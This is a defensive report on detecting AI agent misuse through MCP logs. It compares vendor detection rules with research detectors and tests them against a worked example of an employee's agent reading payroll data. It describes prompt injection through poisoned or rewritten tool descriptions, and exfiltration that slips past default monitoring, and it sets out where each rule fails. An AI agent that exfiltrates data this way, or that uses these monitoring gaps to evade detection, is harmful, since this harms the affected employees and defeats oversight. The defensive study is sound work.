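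The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR's own risk report had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The proposal covers the companies that develop the models, so a business that only uses agents would have to create its own log, which could include only the incidents its monitoring caught.

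## Detection rules published for company use

Several security vendors publish detection rules for MCP, which give a company a starting point for catching a departing employee's data export or an agent that reads the payroll table when it shouldn't. A detection rule is a saved search that runs over collected logs and picks out events for an analyst to examine. The vendors document what each rule matches and which log fields it needs, but they publish almost nothing on how often the rules catch real misuse.

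### How events reach the central log

Many companies copy their security logs into one searchable system, known as a SIEM (security information and event management). Griggs, in *The double-edged sword of MCP*, written for the security company Red Canary, lists five sources for an agent's activity:

- endpoint records of programs and files on laptops and servers
- logs of logins and cloud activity
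- application logs, which hold whatever an MCP server's developer chose to record
- logs from proxies that route requests to AI models
- the prompts themselves

Griggs thinks application logs may be the most detailed. Database audit logs aren't on the list, although a company can usually send them to the same system.

The collection method depends on the source. Security software on an employee's laptop reports which programs started, which files changed and which addresses those programs contacted. For MCP servers, Soto's *When AI Tools Turn Against You* introduces an add-on for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Its scripts capture a server's messages, and the add-on splits them into searchable fields. Microsoft's products record events from agents, tools and gateways in a table named `CloudAppEvents`, according to the company's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity*.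 Analysts can search the table and turn useful searches into rules.

These sources don't share a format. The tool's name has at least three labels. The rules in Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a Datadog guide, look for it in `metadata.tool.name`. The OpenTelemetry conventions put it in `gen_ai.tool.name`, though OpenObserve, a monitoring software vendor, describes them as still experimental. Splunk's *MCP Postgres Suspicious Query* looks for it in `method`, a field that holds `tools/call` in an actual MCP request like Marta's. Somebody has to translate between the formats. If the translation is wrong, the rule matches nothing, and the lack of alerts can be mistaken for a lack of incidents.

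Mooney recommends a standard log structure for the servers a company runs itself. With third-party servers, the company can detect only what the provider's logs contain.

Login records may also fail to show whether an employee or an agent using the employee's account opened a file, because, as Griggs points out, agents use the same access routes as people. A company can tell them apart by giving agents their own access keys or an identifying string, but it has to do this before an investigation begins.

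### Fixed rules and baselines

A fixed rule tests each event against a condition written in advance, such as whether a query contains the word "password". It works from the first day, and an analyst can see at once why it fired. But it doesn't account for what is normal at the company, so an administrator who resets passwords every morning will trigger it each time.

A baseline rule compares an event with the company's own history. The simplest version flags a value that has not appeared for a set period. Elastic, another SIEM vendor, calls this a "new terms" rule and uses a seven-day window in its rules for AI tools. Datadog's anomaly detection compares a count with its usual level. Such rules can catch activity that nobody thought to list, but they also flag legitimate but rare work. Under a seven-day window, a program that runs only for the monthly accounts looks new every month. Misuse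 that was already under way when recording began becomes part of the baseline.

### Discovery: contact with new servers

AI applications on a laptop keep their list of servers in settings files. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025), last updated in October 2026, fires when a program changes one of these files for the first time in a week. The rule needs the file's path, the kind of change and the location of the program that made it. Elastic warns that software updates, newly installed editor extensions and downloaded projects can also trigger it, and labels its noise "medium". The rule's dozens of exclusions for caches, logs and temporary files suggest that routine activity set off earlier versions quite often.

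The rule checks whether the program changing the settings is familiar, but it doesn't check the server being added. If Jonas adds his database server through an assistant that rewrites its own settings every day, the rule raises no alert.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) covers the next step, when an AI program contacts an outside address. It runs only on macOS data and needs the program's name and the destination's domain. It fires when a listed program tries to reach a domain that hasn't appeared in the past seven days. The rule exempts about 100 familiar domains, including those of large cloud providers, so it could miss a developer's unapproved copy of the contracts server on one of those platforms. It will also raise false alarms when a vendor moves its service to a new address or a developer runs an authorized test of an integration.

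Neither rule consults a list of approved servers, so both detect what is new rather than what is unapproved. Microsoft's Defender, a security product for company computers, comes closer to detecting what is unapproved. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) describes a preview feature that finds more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS. It also records the MCP servers they connect to and settings such as automatic approval. Shteinberg suggests an alert for any newly found agent with a risky configuration on a computer tied to a privileged account. A new administrator's approved setup could also trigger this alert.

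Nebulock, which sells tools for finding intruders, recommends recording which server packages AI applications start and investigating any that are new to the company. This requires full command lines and a record of which program started each process. Nebulock says normal use quickly settles into the same packages and users. That seems plausible for a sales department but less so for developers, and Nebulock gives no figures for either.

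### Tool listing: request counts and changed definitions

We found no published rule for detecting unusual numbers or times of `tools/list` requests. The data for such a rule can be collected, since OpenObserve describes recording every listing request at the server, but caching would make a shared threshold hard to set. Some existing rules could be mistaken for one because of their names or conditions. For example, Splunk's *MCP Github Suspicious Operation* matches requests to list an organization's repositories and members rather than requests to list tools.

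Changed definitions are easier to detect. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, an unsigned blog post, gives a working rule. When a company approves a tool, it stores a hash of the tool's name, description and argument schema. Each time a server returns its tool list, the gateway computes the hash again:

```
flag the tool if a stored hash exists
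and hash(current description) ≠ stored hash
```

The log needs the server's name, the tool's name and the hashes. The post recommends covering the schema as well as the description, but its published query compares only the description, so a company that copies the query will miss changes to the schema. The rule also needs a gateway, because common AI applications don't write the tool list to any log a SIEM can read. It doesn't cover servers on laptops.

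The main source of false alarms is ordinary updates, such as a maintainer rewording three tool descriptions. trackr.live suggests sending a change to a re-approval queue if the server's version number also changed, and alerting the security team if it did not. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but somebody has to read the queue because the server reports its own version and a malicious one could change the number to avoid an alert. trackr.live advises excluding development servers from the rule because they change constantly.

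A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same. The malicious line in `postmark-mcp` was in the program's code, and there is no public evidence that the tool's description changed with it. If the description stayed the same, this rule would not have raised an alert while the server copied every email.

If an attacker changes a tool's description, the consequences may be hard to spot. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance department's agent, which uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The attacker changes the server's description after approval. When an analyst then asks a routine question, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary to that server, while the analyst gets a normal answer. Microsoft says no alert may fire under default settings, because each step is within the agent's usual permissions. It presents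 this as a pattern seen in practice but names no affected company. It advises reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions, and alerting on new destinations, expanded parameters and unusual queries.

### Data access: volume, first use and refusals

Mooney's volume rule fires when the number of tool calls to a server differs from its usual level. It needs the server's name and, if the company wants to focus on risky tools, the tool's name. A sudden rise could come from an attack, a misconfigured server or the finance department closing its books. Mooney suggests excluding test servers.

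This rule counts calls rather than records, so if Marta's departing colleague fetches all nine thousand contracts in one call, the count rises by one. We found no published MCP rule based on the number of rows returned. The introduction to Splunk's *Suspicious MCP Activities*, a collection of five rules, mentions high-volume extraction and unusual hours, but none of the rules tests for either. The nearest match in the list of Elastic rules at detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, flags users who send many long requests to an AI model and get large responses. It measures traffic with the model, which may be large because someone is summarizing a long report.

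There was also no published rule for detecting a person's first use of a tool. Mooney lists detecting calls to sensitive tools by new users, or outside typical hours, as a next step for companies. A first-use rule would need a reliable user name, a tool name and a time. New employees would trigger it in their first week, and a whole department would trigger it on the day IT added a tool.

To detect repeated refusals, Mooney applies the same anomaly detection to calls that end with HTTP status 401 or 500. A 401 means the server did not accept the caller's login, and a 500 means something failed inside the server, so an expired token or a crashed database produces the same codes. The example leaves out 403, the usual code for a caller who is logged in but lacks permission. That refusal would matter most if an agent tried one forbidden table after another. OpenObserve also notes that a failed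 tool run often comes back as a successful response with an error marker inside, so a rule that checks only the status code would count it as a success.

### Data access: sensitive reads and what follows them

Splunk's five rules are all fixed rules. *MCP Postgres Suspicious Query* covers database queries. The GitHub rule, *MCP Sensitive System File Search* and *MCP Prompt Injection* also have their own pages. The fifth rule covers script files that an agent writes.

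| Rule | What it matches | Fields it needs | Harmless look-alikes that Splunk lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres Suspicious Query | Words such as "password" and "secret"; grants of administrator rights; queries about the database's own structure | Query text | User management, password resets, software checking table structure |
| Sensitive System File Search | Reads of, and searches for, keys, passwords and settings files | Tool name, file path, search pattern | Developers looking for settings, security audits, new staff exploring code |
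| Github Suspicious Operation | Searches for secrets; listing of repositories and members; changes to build and protection settings | Tool name, query text, file path | Code clean-ups, authorized scans for secrets, routine administration |
| Script files | Scripts written through a server | File path and content | Developers and administrators generating scripts |
| Prompt Injection | Known phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions | Previews of arguments and results | Security research, training material, quoted examples |

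Only the prompt-injection rule creates an alert. The other four are "hunting" rules, which produce results for an analyst to review. The database rule is off until a company enables it, and by default it runs once an hour on events between 10 and 70 minutes old. A query at 10:42 would appear in the results at 11:00, but one at 10:51 would not appear until noon. Splunk recommends running it every 5 to 15 minutes. The rule groups its results by computer, not by person, so an analyst would learn that the contracts server ran a suspicious query but would have to find Marta's name elsewhere.

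Soto acknowledges a weakness of fixed word lists, which is that a harmful instruction and a harmless one can be identical. Mooney offers an alternative, a baseline rule that fires when the text of a tool's query differs from queries in earlier logs, so nobody has to list every forbidden word. This works best when queries have a regular form, such as a ticket search that always includes a state and a severity. On a server where employees ask free-form questions, almost every query could look new.

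Reading sensitive data may be part of someone's job, so a read followed by an attempt to send the data out is a stronger sign of misuse. We found no published rule that connects a read of business records through one MCP tool with a later email or upload through another. The detection.fyi list includes an Elastic rule for an AI program that encodes or compresses data and then uses the network. The rule relies on endpoint records, so it can't distinguish customer records from personal files, and a backup could look similar. It would also miss an agent that sends text without encoding or compressing it.

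Microsoft recommends using Purview, its product for preventing data leaks, to inspect the arguments of tool calls and block sensitive data in them. This could stop the invoice summary if Purview recognized it as sensitive, but an authorized payment that contains a supplier's bank details may look the same. Microsoft also says its SIEM, Sentinel, can connect server records with an agent's other activity, but only after the company arranges for the server to produce those records. A rule for new destinations would not have helped in the invoice case, because the data went to a server the company had already approved.

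Nebulock describes a longer sequence on one computer, in which an AI application starts a server, the server contacts an unknown domain, and something reads stored credentials. Nebulock says this sequence confirms malicious behavior, but a developer who installs a new server and logs in to it for the first time could produce all three events. The sequence is still a better reason to call the developer than any one event alone.

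### Marta's renewal question and a payroll read

Suppose Marta's company has installed all these rules and translated its log fields correctly. On an ordinary morning, her question about renewals leads to one call to `list_contracts`, which returns fourteen rows.

On another morning, she asks the same question. By now the contracts server also has a general tool that accepts SQL, and `svc_contracts` can read the payroll table because a bonus report once needed it. After fetching the contracts, the agent uses the new tool to read the sales staff's salaries and bank details. The results below are based on the rules' published conditions, not on a test run.

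| Rule | Ordinary question | Added payroll read |
|---|---|---|
| New domain or changed settings (Elastic) | No alert | No alert; the server and settings are the same |
| Changed tool description (trackr.live) | No alert | No alert, unless a changed description led to the read |
| Number of calls (Mooney) | No alert | Probably none, for one extra call |
| Repeated errors (Mooney) | No alert | No alert; the database allowed the read |
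| Unusual query text (Mooney) | Probably none | Possible, if earlier queries had a regular form |
| Database queries (Splunk) | No match | No match on salaries or bank details |
| Injection phrases (Splunk) | No match | A match only if the log captured one of the listed phrases |

The database rule looks for credentials, so it would not match a query for salaries. But an agent that doesn't know where payroll data is may first query the database for a list of its tables, and the rule does match those queries. Reporting software makes the same queries when it starts, so an analyst might well dismiss the result.

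The baseline on query text is the most likely to trigger an automatic alert, but whether it does depends on how varied the tool's earlier queries were. A query about payroll should stand out if only the reporting team has used the tool, always to ask about contracts, but it may not if Marta's colleagues have spent months asking it whatever they liked.

The logs would be more useful in a later investigation. If they recorded a personal token and full arguments, an investigator who already suspected something could find Marta's name, the time and the exact payroll query within minutes, but would then need the assistant's own record to establish that Marta never asked for salaries.

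### Measured results and company practice

None of these vendors reports recall, precision or a false-positive rate from a company that uses its MCP rules. Splunk marks its rules as passing tests that replay a prepared dataset. Passing shows that a rule matches the examples it should match, but not how it performs on real traffic. trackr.live writes that alerts from development servers are the most common reason companies switch off rules that detect changed descriptions, but it gives no count.

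For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from eight internet and financial technology companies. Only 20% reported proactive defenses, such as detection of prompt injection. One developer's team relied on permissions and audit logs. The researchers call audit and monitoring inadequate. Sixteen participants mentioned a lack of standard diagnostic tools, and the researchers describe diagnostic logs as often incomplete or unstructured. Those comments concerned broken software rather than misuse, but rules that search for named fields will work poorly on the same logs.

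Only 30% of teams had separate permissions for individual functions. Most distinguished only between administrators and regular users. This weakens the rule that detects repeated refusals, because a server that lets every regular user read everything will rarely refuse a request.

The sample is small, and if the percentages refer to the 20 participants, 20% is four people and 30% is six. The researchers chose experienced MCP users, who may work at better-prepared companies than most, and relied on what they said about their own teams. Nobody in the published results describes installing a vendor's detection rule. Chen and colleagues also report nearly zero risk of data leakage at the financial companies, which avoid connections to outside services. That conclusion is too strong because it holds better for outside attackers than for employees, and the payroll read would have happened entirely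 inside the company.

### What full logs expose

The more useful rules need logs that include content. The database rule needs the query, the injection rule needs previews of what the agent sent and received, and Griggs also wants the prompts, to trace an action back to the request that caused it. Logging any of these stores a second copy of sensitive material. For example, a preview of the payroll result could add somebody's salary to the log.

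Employees' own requests can be just as sensitive. If Marta asks her AI agent to move a client meeting because she has a hospital appointment, a prompt log records the appointment. She might reasonably expect her employer to check what the agent did with company data, but not to keep a searchable record of her health information.

Access tokens can reach the central log from laptops as well as from server logs. Nebulock reports that people often put tokens in the command that connects an assistant to a remote server, and endpoint software records the whole command.

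One remedy is to leave content out from the start. OpenTelemetry's conventions avoid recording prompts and replies by default, although OpenObserve says that engineers often need this content to explain a bad answer. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, marks the sensitivity of each field in its documentation. For example, it marks the name of an MCP method as containing no personal data and the text of a log message as containing some. A company could use such labels to record only safe fields, but it could then no longer use the Splunk rules that read queries and previews. Controlled tests have measured how much worse detectors perform with only metadata.

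Redaction keeps the record but removes the sensitive parts. The software company Red Hat advises logging each tool call with its parameters after scrubbing sensitive information, and it also wants investigators to be able to trace each call to the prompt that led to it. These aims conflict because if the software replaces a customer's name with a blank, an investigator can see that someone searched for a customer but not whom to notify. The software also has to recognize what is sensitive, which is harder for a sentence about a hospital appointment than for a token with a distinctive format.

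Hashing preserves a little more information. If the log stores a hash of the customer's name, an analyst can tell that two calls concerned the same customer without learning who it was. But a rule can't search a hash for the word "password", and plain hashes protect short values poorly, because anyone with the log could hash every plausible salary and see which one matches. Tool descriptions normally contain no personal data, so these limits don't matter for them, and the rule from trackr.live works without storing the text.

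A company can also keep all the content and limit who may search it. Canale and Soulis advise making this decision before any laptop scans begin. Automated rules can still run on the full text, but investigations are slower because an analyst who gets an alert at midnight may have to wait for someone to approve access to the query behind it. The limits also don't protect the content from an intruder who breaks into the log or an administrator who misuses it.

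## Controlled tests of detectors on tool-call records

In a controlled test, researchers know which sessions contain an attack, so they can count how many attacks a detector catches and how much harmless work it flags. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used such a test on MCP tool calls to compare detectors that could read the content of each call with detectors that had only metadata.

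A session here means all the tool calls an agent makes for one task. To use such a detector, a company would first have to group its calls into sessions, for example by trace identifier.

### How a session becomes a graph

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to find the contracts due for renewal and email the list to her manager. The assistant calls `list_contracts` and then the email tool. Zavrak's program turns the session into a graph, in which each call is a point and a line joins it to the next call.

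A different kind of line marks data that moved between calls. The program draws one if a later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of an earlier call's reply or any of that reply's first five words that is longer than four characters. For example, if the list of contracts begins with a customer called Hartmann and that name appears in the email, a line joins the two calls. The program ignores replies longer than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches, so an export of nine thousand contracts would produce no such line.

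Each point also carries numbers that describe its call. Zavrak tested two sets of them:

- *Metadata features* are the tool's name, a number computed by hashing the arguments, and the length of the reply.
- *Content features* are two embeddings, one of the arguments and one of the reply. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These cover only the first 512 characters of each text.

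The metadata set leaves out the user name, time of day and network destination, all of which a gateway can log. A poor score for it is therefore not evidence against a rule that flags, for example, an employee's first use of a payroll tool.

A graph neural network then adjusts the numbers at each point according to its neighbors and combines all the points into one score for the session. Zavrak tried three versions, GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT, and compared them with a plain neural network that ignores the lines and with four older methods, including XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

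### Altered sessions and the AUROC score

The main data set, RAS-Eval, supplied 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, covering 80 tasks that involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. About 82% of the attacks altered both the arguments an agent sent and the replies it received, and the rest altered only one of these. A second set, ATBench, has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions that use 2,084 different tools.

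About 86% of the RAS-Eval sessions contain an attack. No company has traffic like that, so a detector's precision on this data would say little about its precision at work. Zavrak's main measure is therefore AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are:

```
AUROC = probability that a random attacked session
        scores higher than a random harmless one
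```

An AUROC of 0.917 means that the detector ranks the attacked session above the unattacked one in about 92 of every 100 pairs. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. AUROC doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold, and the number of alarms at realistic attack rates has to be calculated separately.

### Scores with and without content

GraphSAGE scored 0.640 on RAS-Eval with metadata alone and 0.917 with content. The attacks mostly replaced text without changing which tools were called, so attacked and harmless sessions often looked alike to a detector that couldn't read the content. The metadata score varied considerably over the three runs (standard deviation 0.106), but the gap between the two scores was much larger, at 0.277.

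The other methods also did well once they had content. Each figure below is an average of three runs on RAS-Eval.

| Method, with content features | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Plain neural network | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

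The random forest had the best score on ATBench, 0.784, compared with 0.974 on the other data set. On ATBench, it caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions, typically two or three calls, and to subtler attacks. The difference is a good reason not to rank two detectors by scores from different data.

Recall also depended heavily on what the attacker had changed. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the sessions with altered arguments and replies, 81.8% of those with only altered replies, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those with only altered arguments. With so few cases, the true figure for altered arguments could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other two. Replacing one file path or document number barely changes the embedding of the arguments.

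This may be the study's most worrying result for a company, because a changed customer number or region in a call to `list_contracts` is this kind of alteration. Marta's departing colleague would be even harder to catch, because nothing in his session has been altered. He asks for every contract, the agent sends the arguments he wanted, and the database returns genuine rows. RAS-Eval's attacks don't include a case like his.

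### Why simple models did as well as graph models

For each session, XGBoost received only the average and maximum of each content number across all the calls, which discards the graph's lines and the order of the calls. It still scored higher than GraphSAGE. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, used the same averaged numbers as XGBoost and matched GraphSAGE.

Zavrak concludes that the useful signal is in the embeddings. This fits the way the attacks work, because when someone rewrites a reply, the evidence is in that reply's text, and averaging over a short session preserves most of it. The neighboring calls add little. The neural networks also had few harmless sessions to learn from, which may partly explain why they performed worse.

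On this evidence, a company has no reason to prefer a product because it uses graphs. But the data contain few attacks that depend on the order of the calls. A detector that averages over all the calls can't tell whether an agent read contracts before or after sending an email, and the email could leak the contracts only if the agent read them first. Zavrak accepts that graphs might help more on other data.

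The study also tested whether a detector could learn mostly from harmless sessions, which companies have in abundance. Zavrak first trained a graph network on harmless sessions alone and then refined it with labeled ones. With 5% of the labels, it scored 0.556, compared with 0.707 for a network that skipped the first stage. With all the labels, the two scored about the same. The network that skipped the first stage scored 0.800 with 10% of the labels, but that is roughly 350 labeled sessions, most of them attacks. Few companies could collect that many from their own logs.

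### What happens when training and test share tasks

A detector should be tested on sessions that were not used to develop it. The usual method is to split the available sessions at random, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. But RAS-Eval contains many sessions for each of its 80 tasks, so a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets.

Zavrak compared this with a division by task, in which no test task appeared in training:

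| Features | Separate tasks | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

With shared tasks, the metadata detector looks good enough to buy. Zavrak's explanation is that it memorized the tasks. Each task uses its own few tools with similar arguments, so their names and hashes act as a signature. For example, if several attacked sessions in training replaced a date with the same false date, the hash would be the same each time, and the detector could recognize it in the test without having learned anything general about attacks. (The table's scores are for GAT, although the paper elsewhere credits the same 0.640 to GraphSAGE.)

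A company whose staff ask the same questions every week might benefit from some memorization by the detector. But it would need attacked versions of those tasks for training, and the detector would do worse when someone attacked a different task. A buyer should ask a vendor how it divided its test data, since that choice alone changed the result by 0.258 here.

The current version of RAS-Eval won't directly reproduce these figures. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised benchmark with 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks.

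### Does the content score carry over to other data?

The content score may also be too high because the harmless sessions in RAS-Eval came from eight language models, while every attacked session came from one, glm-4-flash. A detector that reads content could partly be recognizing how that model writes. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model (AUROC 0.41), but the data had too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to repeat the main test with that model alone. The doubt therefore affects the content score much more than the metadata score, and the gap between them may be overstated.

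Detectors trained on one benchmark can fail on another. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of the designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues found surface features, such as fixed attack phrases, that separated the attacks from the harmless runs, and a detector that relies on those features has little to use in data that lacks them.

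The test was hard because the tools, the attacks and the definition of a successful attack all changed at once. The researchers built most of the detectors themselves and did not test Zavrak's. But a company that installs a detector trained on a public benchmark would face much the same changes.

Tools missing from the training data cause problems for detectors even within one benchmark. When fewer than about half of the calls in a test used tools from the training data, the detectors that had ranked best did worse than simpler ones. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, because it trained the detectors to work without them.

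One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did work without training on either benchmark, scoring 0.930 on AgentDojo. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It reads the tool call's arguments but not the returned data, and it needs the user's request. At Marta's company, only the host has her question, so a gateway could not run this check by itself.

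### TraceAegis and the usual order of calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. It needs past normal sessions from the same agent, but no examples of attacks. It is designed to work from a gateway's record of each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls, without the agent's instructions or internal reasoning.

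One of the test agents helps patients at a clinic. It looks up keywords for their symptoms, gets a recommended department and fetches that department's checklist. TraceAegis handles such an agent in four steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to their order in past sessions. The checklists of different departments share a level, because the agent may fetch them in any order.
2. It cuts each session into short units, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopedics checklist.
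3. A language model summarizes when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
4. In a new session, it flags any unit it hasn't recorded before as a violation of order. If the order is familiar, a language model checks the conditions and flags a mismatch, such as foot pain that leads to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests, with 300 abnormal sessions for each. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 289 of the abnormal clinic sessions and 280 of the abnormal purchasing sessions. The published precision implies about ten false alarms for the clinic agent, apparently among 300 harmless sessions.

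In purchasing, it caught all 150 sessions with an unfamiliar order but only 130 of the 150 in which the order was familiar and the content was wrong. The choice of language model mattered a great deal for the second group. With Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis caught just 64 of them. (Zavrak's overview of earlier work lists TraceAegis as needing no language model during detection, but Liu and colleagues use one to check the conditions.)

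TraceAegis suits both agents because they follow a fixed procedure. Marta's assistant answers whatever the sales department asks, so it will often call tools in a new order. The check on order would flag many of those sessions, at least until the company had recorded a large number of normal ones. The departing colleague's single call to `list_contracts` would pass that check because everybody in the department makes the same call. TraceAegis would flag it only if the summarized conditions happened to exclude a request covering all regions.

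### AegisMCP and what metadata can reveal

*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) works without storing the arguments or replies of tool calls, and its results complicate the conclusion that metadata isn't enough. It was built for homes where an AI agent controls locks, cameras and appliances. It records when an agent registers a new MCP server, when the agent calls a tool, where the resulting network traffic goes, and the number of bytes in that traffic.

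Every ten seconds, the detector builds a graph of recent activity and scores the new connections in it. The score rises if the detector hasn't recorded that type of connection recently, if the session contains an unusual chain of calls, or if a call closely follows the registration of a server. The detector outputs an alert with one of two severity levels and the supporting evidence. It is trained first on harmless traffic and then on a small labeled set that includes attacks.

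In the main test, AegisMCP had an AUROC of 0.985 and caught 55.7% of attacked sessions at a threshold meant to limit false positives to 2%. On the same data, a simpler detector that used only network traffic had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 12.7%. The simpler detector's threshold turned out stricter than necessary, which probably widens the gap. Still, the results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall when a company can tolerate only a few false alarms.

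The 0.985 and Zavrak's 0.640 for metadata are compatible because the two studies tested different attacks and defined metadata differently. Zhan and colleagues staged attacks in which an agent sent data to a new destination or installed a malicious server, and both leave traces in metadata. RAS-Eval's attacks mostly changed text, and Zavrak's features include neither destinations nor server registrations. Whether a company can leave content out of its logs therefore depends on which attacks it most wants to catch. Metadata might reveal contracts being sent to an unfamiliar address, but it is unlikely to reveal a changed customer number.

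AegisMCP's scores warrant more caution than most. The test home was mostly emulated, with 19 simulated devices and one real camera, and the researchers generated its daily activity. They labeled the sessions with rules, such as treating a call to a newly installed server as an attack, and checked only some labels by hand. The detector's features include new servers and unusual destinations, so the test partly measures how well the detector reproduces the labeling rules.

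### MindGuard and poisoned descriptions

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent never called the poisoned tool, so a record of its calls would not identify the source of the attack. MindGuard instead looks for the source by examining the language model's internals.

As a model writes, it assigns weights, known as attention, to the pieces of text in its context. They control how strongly each piece affects the next word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, found that a poisoned description attracts unusually strong attention when the model writes the harmful call, while the user's request attracts little. For each tool that the model didn't call, MindGuard computes a ratio:

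```
ratio = influence of the unused tool's description
        / (influence of the user's request
           + influence of the called tool's description)
```

MindGuard measures influence by removing words that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adding up the squares of the remaining attention weights. If a tool's influence ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the tool responsible. Suppose Marta asks for a list of contracts and the model starts to write an email to a stranger. If an unused weather tool had a high ratio, the security team would know to inspect that tool's description.

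The main test of MindGuard used poisoned tool descriptions from MCPTox, a benchmark based on 45 real MCP servers. On Qwen3-8B with a strict threshold, MindGuard detected 62 of 68 poisoned calls and flagged 0.9% of the harmless ones. When it detected an attack, it identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time on every model tested.

The paper's abstract reports average precision, the precision averaged over possible thresholds, of 94% to 99%. That range matches a test in which the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned descriptions. When the harmless calls came from contexts with a poisoned description that hadn't affected them, the range was 81.6% to 98.1%. The first test is closer to normal operation, and the second to operation after a company has installed a malicious server.

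MindGuard needs no training, but it does need the model's attention weights. A company can read these if it runs an open model, but not if it uses Claude or ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues mainly intend the method for the providers of such proprietary models. They tested it only on small open models. They argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without showing up in the attention weights, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

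### A language model that cleared no session

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to judge OpenTelemetry traces, the kind of record that the MCP project now recommends. The base model had eight billion parameters and already specialized in security. Of the 80,851 training examples, 35,026 were synthetic traces. The finished model correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice questions on security.

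It did far worse with actual traces. Del Rosario gave it 15 harmless and 15 malicious ones and asked it to call each benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Trace | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The model called ten of the 15 harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%. With so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The full table looks even worse, because the model never called a trace benign and applied the "malicious" label to slightly more of the harmless traces than of the malicious ones. If "suspicious" labels had also triggered an alarm, every trace would have triggered one.

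In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. An agent might do the same every week as part of its normal work.

Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and thinks the model learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. A longer prompt, which explained that most company workflows are harmless and gave an example, changed none of the totals. Del Rosario proposes training on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, or letting the model consult a library of normal workflows, but tested neither.

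### Detection after a session and during it

The detectors differ in when they can raise an alarm, which determines what a company can do about it.

| Detector | What it observes | What it needs in advance | What it reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's detectors | Tool names, arguments and replies | Labeled harmless and attacked sessions | One score per session | After the session |
| TraceAegis | Inputs, outputs and order of calls | Normal sessions from the same agent | A violation of order or of conditions | After the session |
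| Del Rosario's model | OpenTelemetry traces | A large training set | One of three labels, with reasons | After the session, as tested |
| AegisMCP | Server registrations, calls and network destinations | Harmless traffic and some labeled attacks | Alerts with a severity and evidence | During the session, every ten seconds |
| MindGuard | The model's attention weights | Access to the model and a threshold | The poisoned call and the tool responsible | Before the call runs |

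A detector that waits for the end of the session can't stop an agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger, though it can help the company work out whom to notify. AegisMCP may raise an alert during a long attack, but an agent can read a table and send it out within ten seconds. Of these detectors, only MindGuard checks a call early enough to block it. A privilege ceiling also does this, using a much simpler rule.

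Waiting until a session is complete provides more evidence and keeps false alarms from interrupting anyone's work. The departing colleague's individual requests look normal, so reviewing the whole evening's calls might be the only realistic chance of detection.

Some harm doesn't appear in the calls. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a script while editing a document. The script secretly creates a folder, which a later step deletes. The log records only that the script ran. The `postmark-mcp` package hid its copying of emails in much the same way. To catch such effects, Fu and colleagues check files and other parts of the system after each call. They can decide in advance what to check because they work in a laboratory with known tasks.

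### Tests of discovery, tool listing and company traffic

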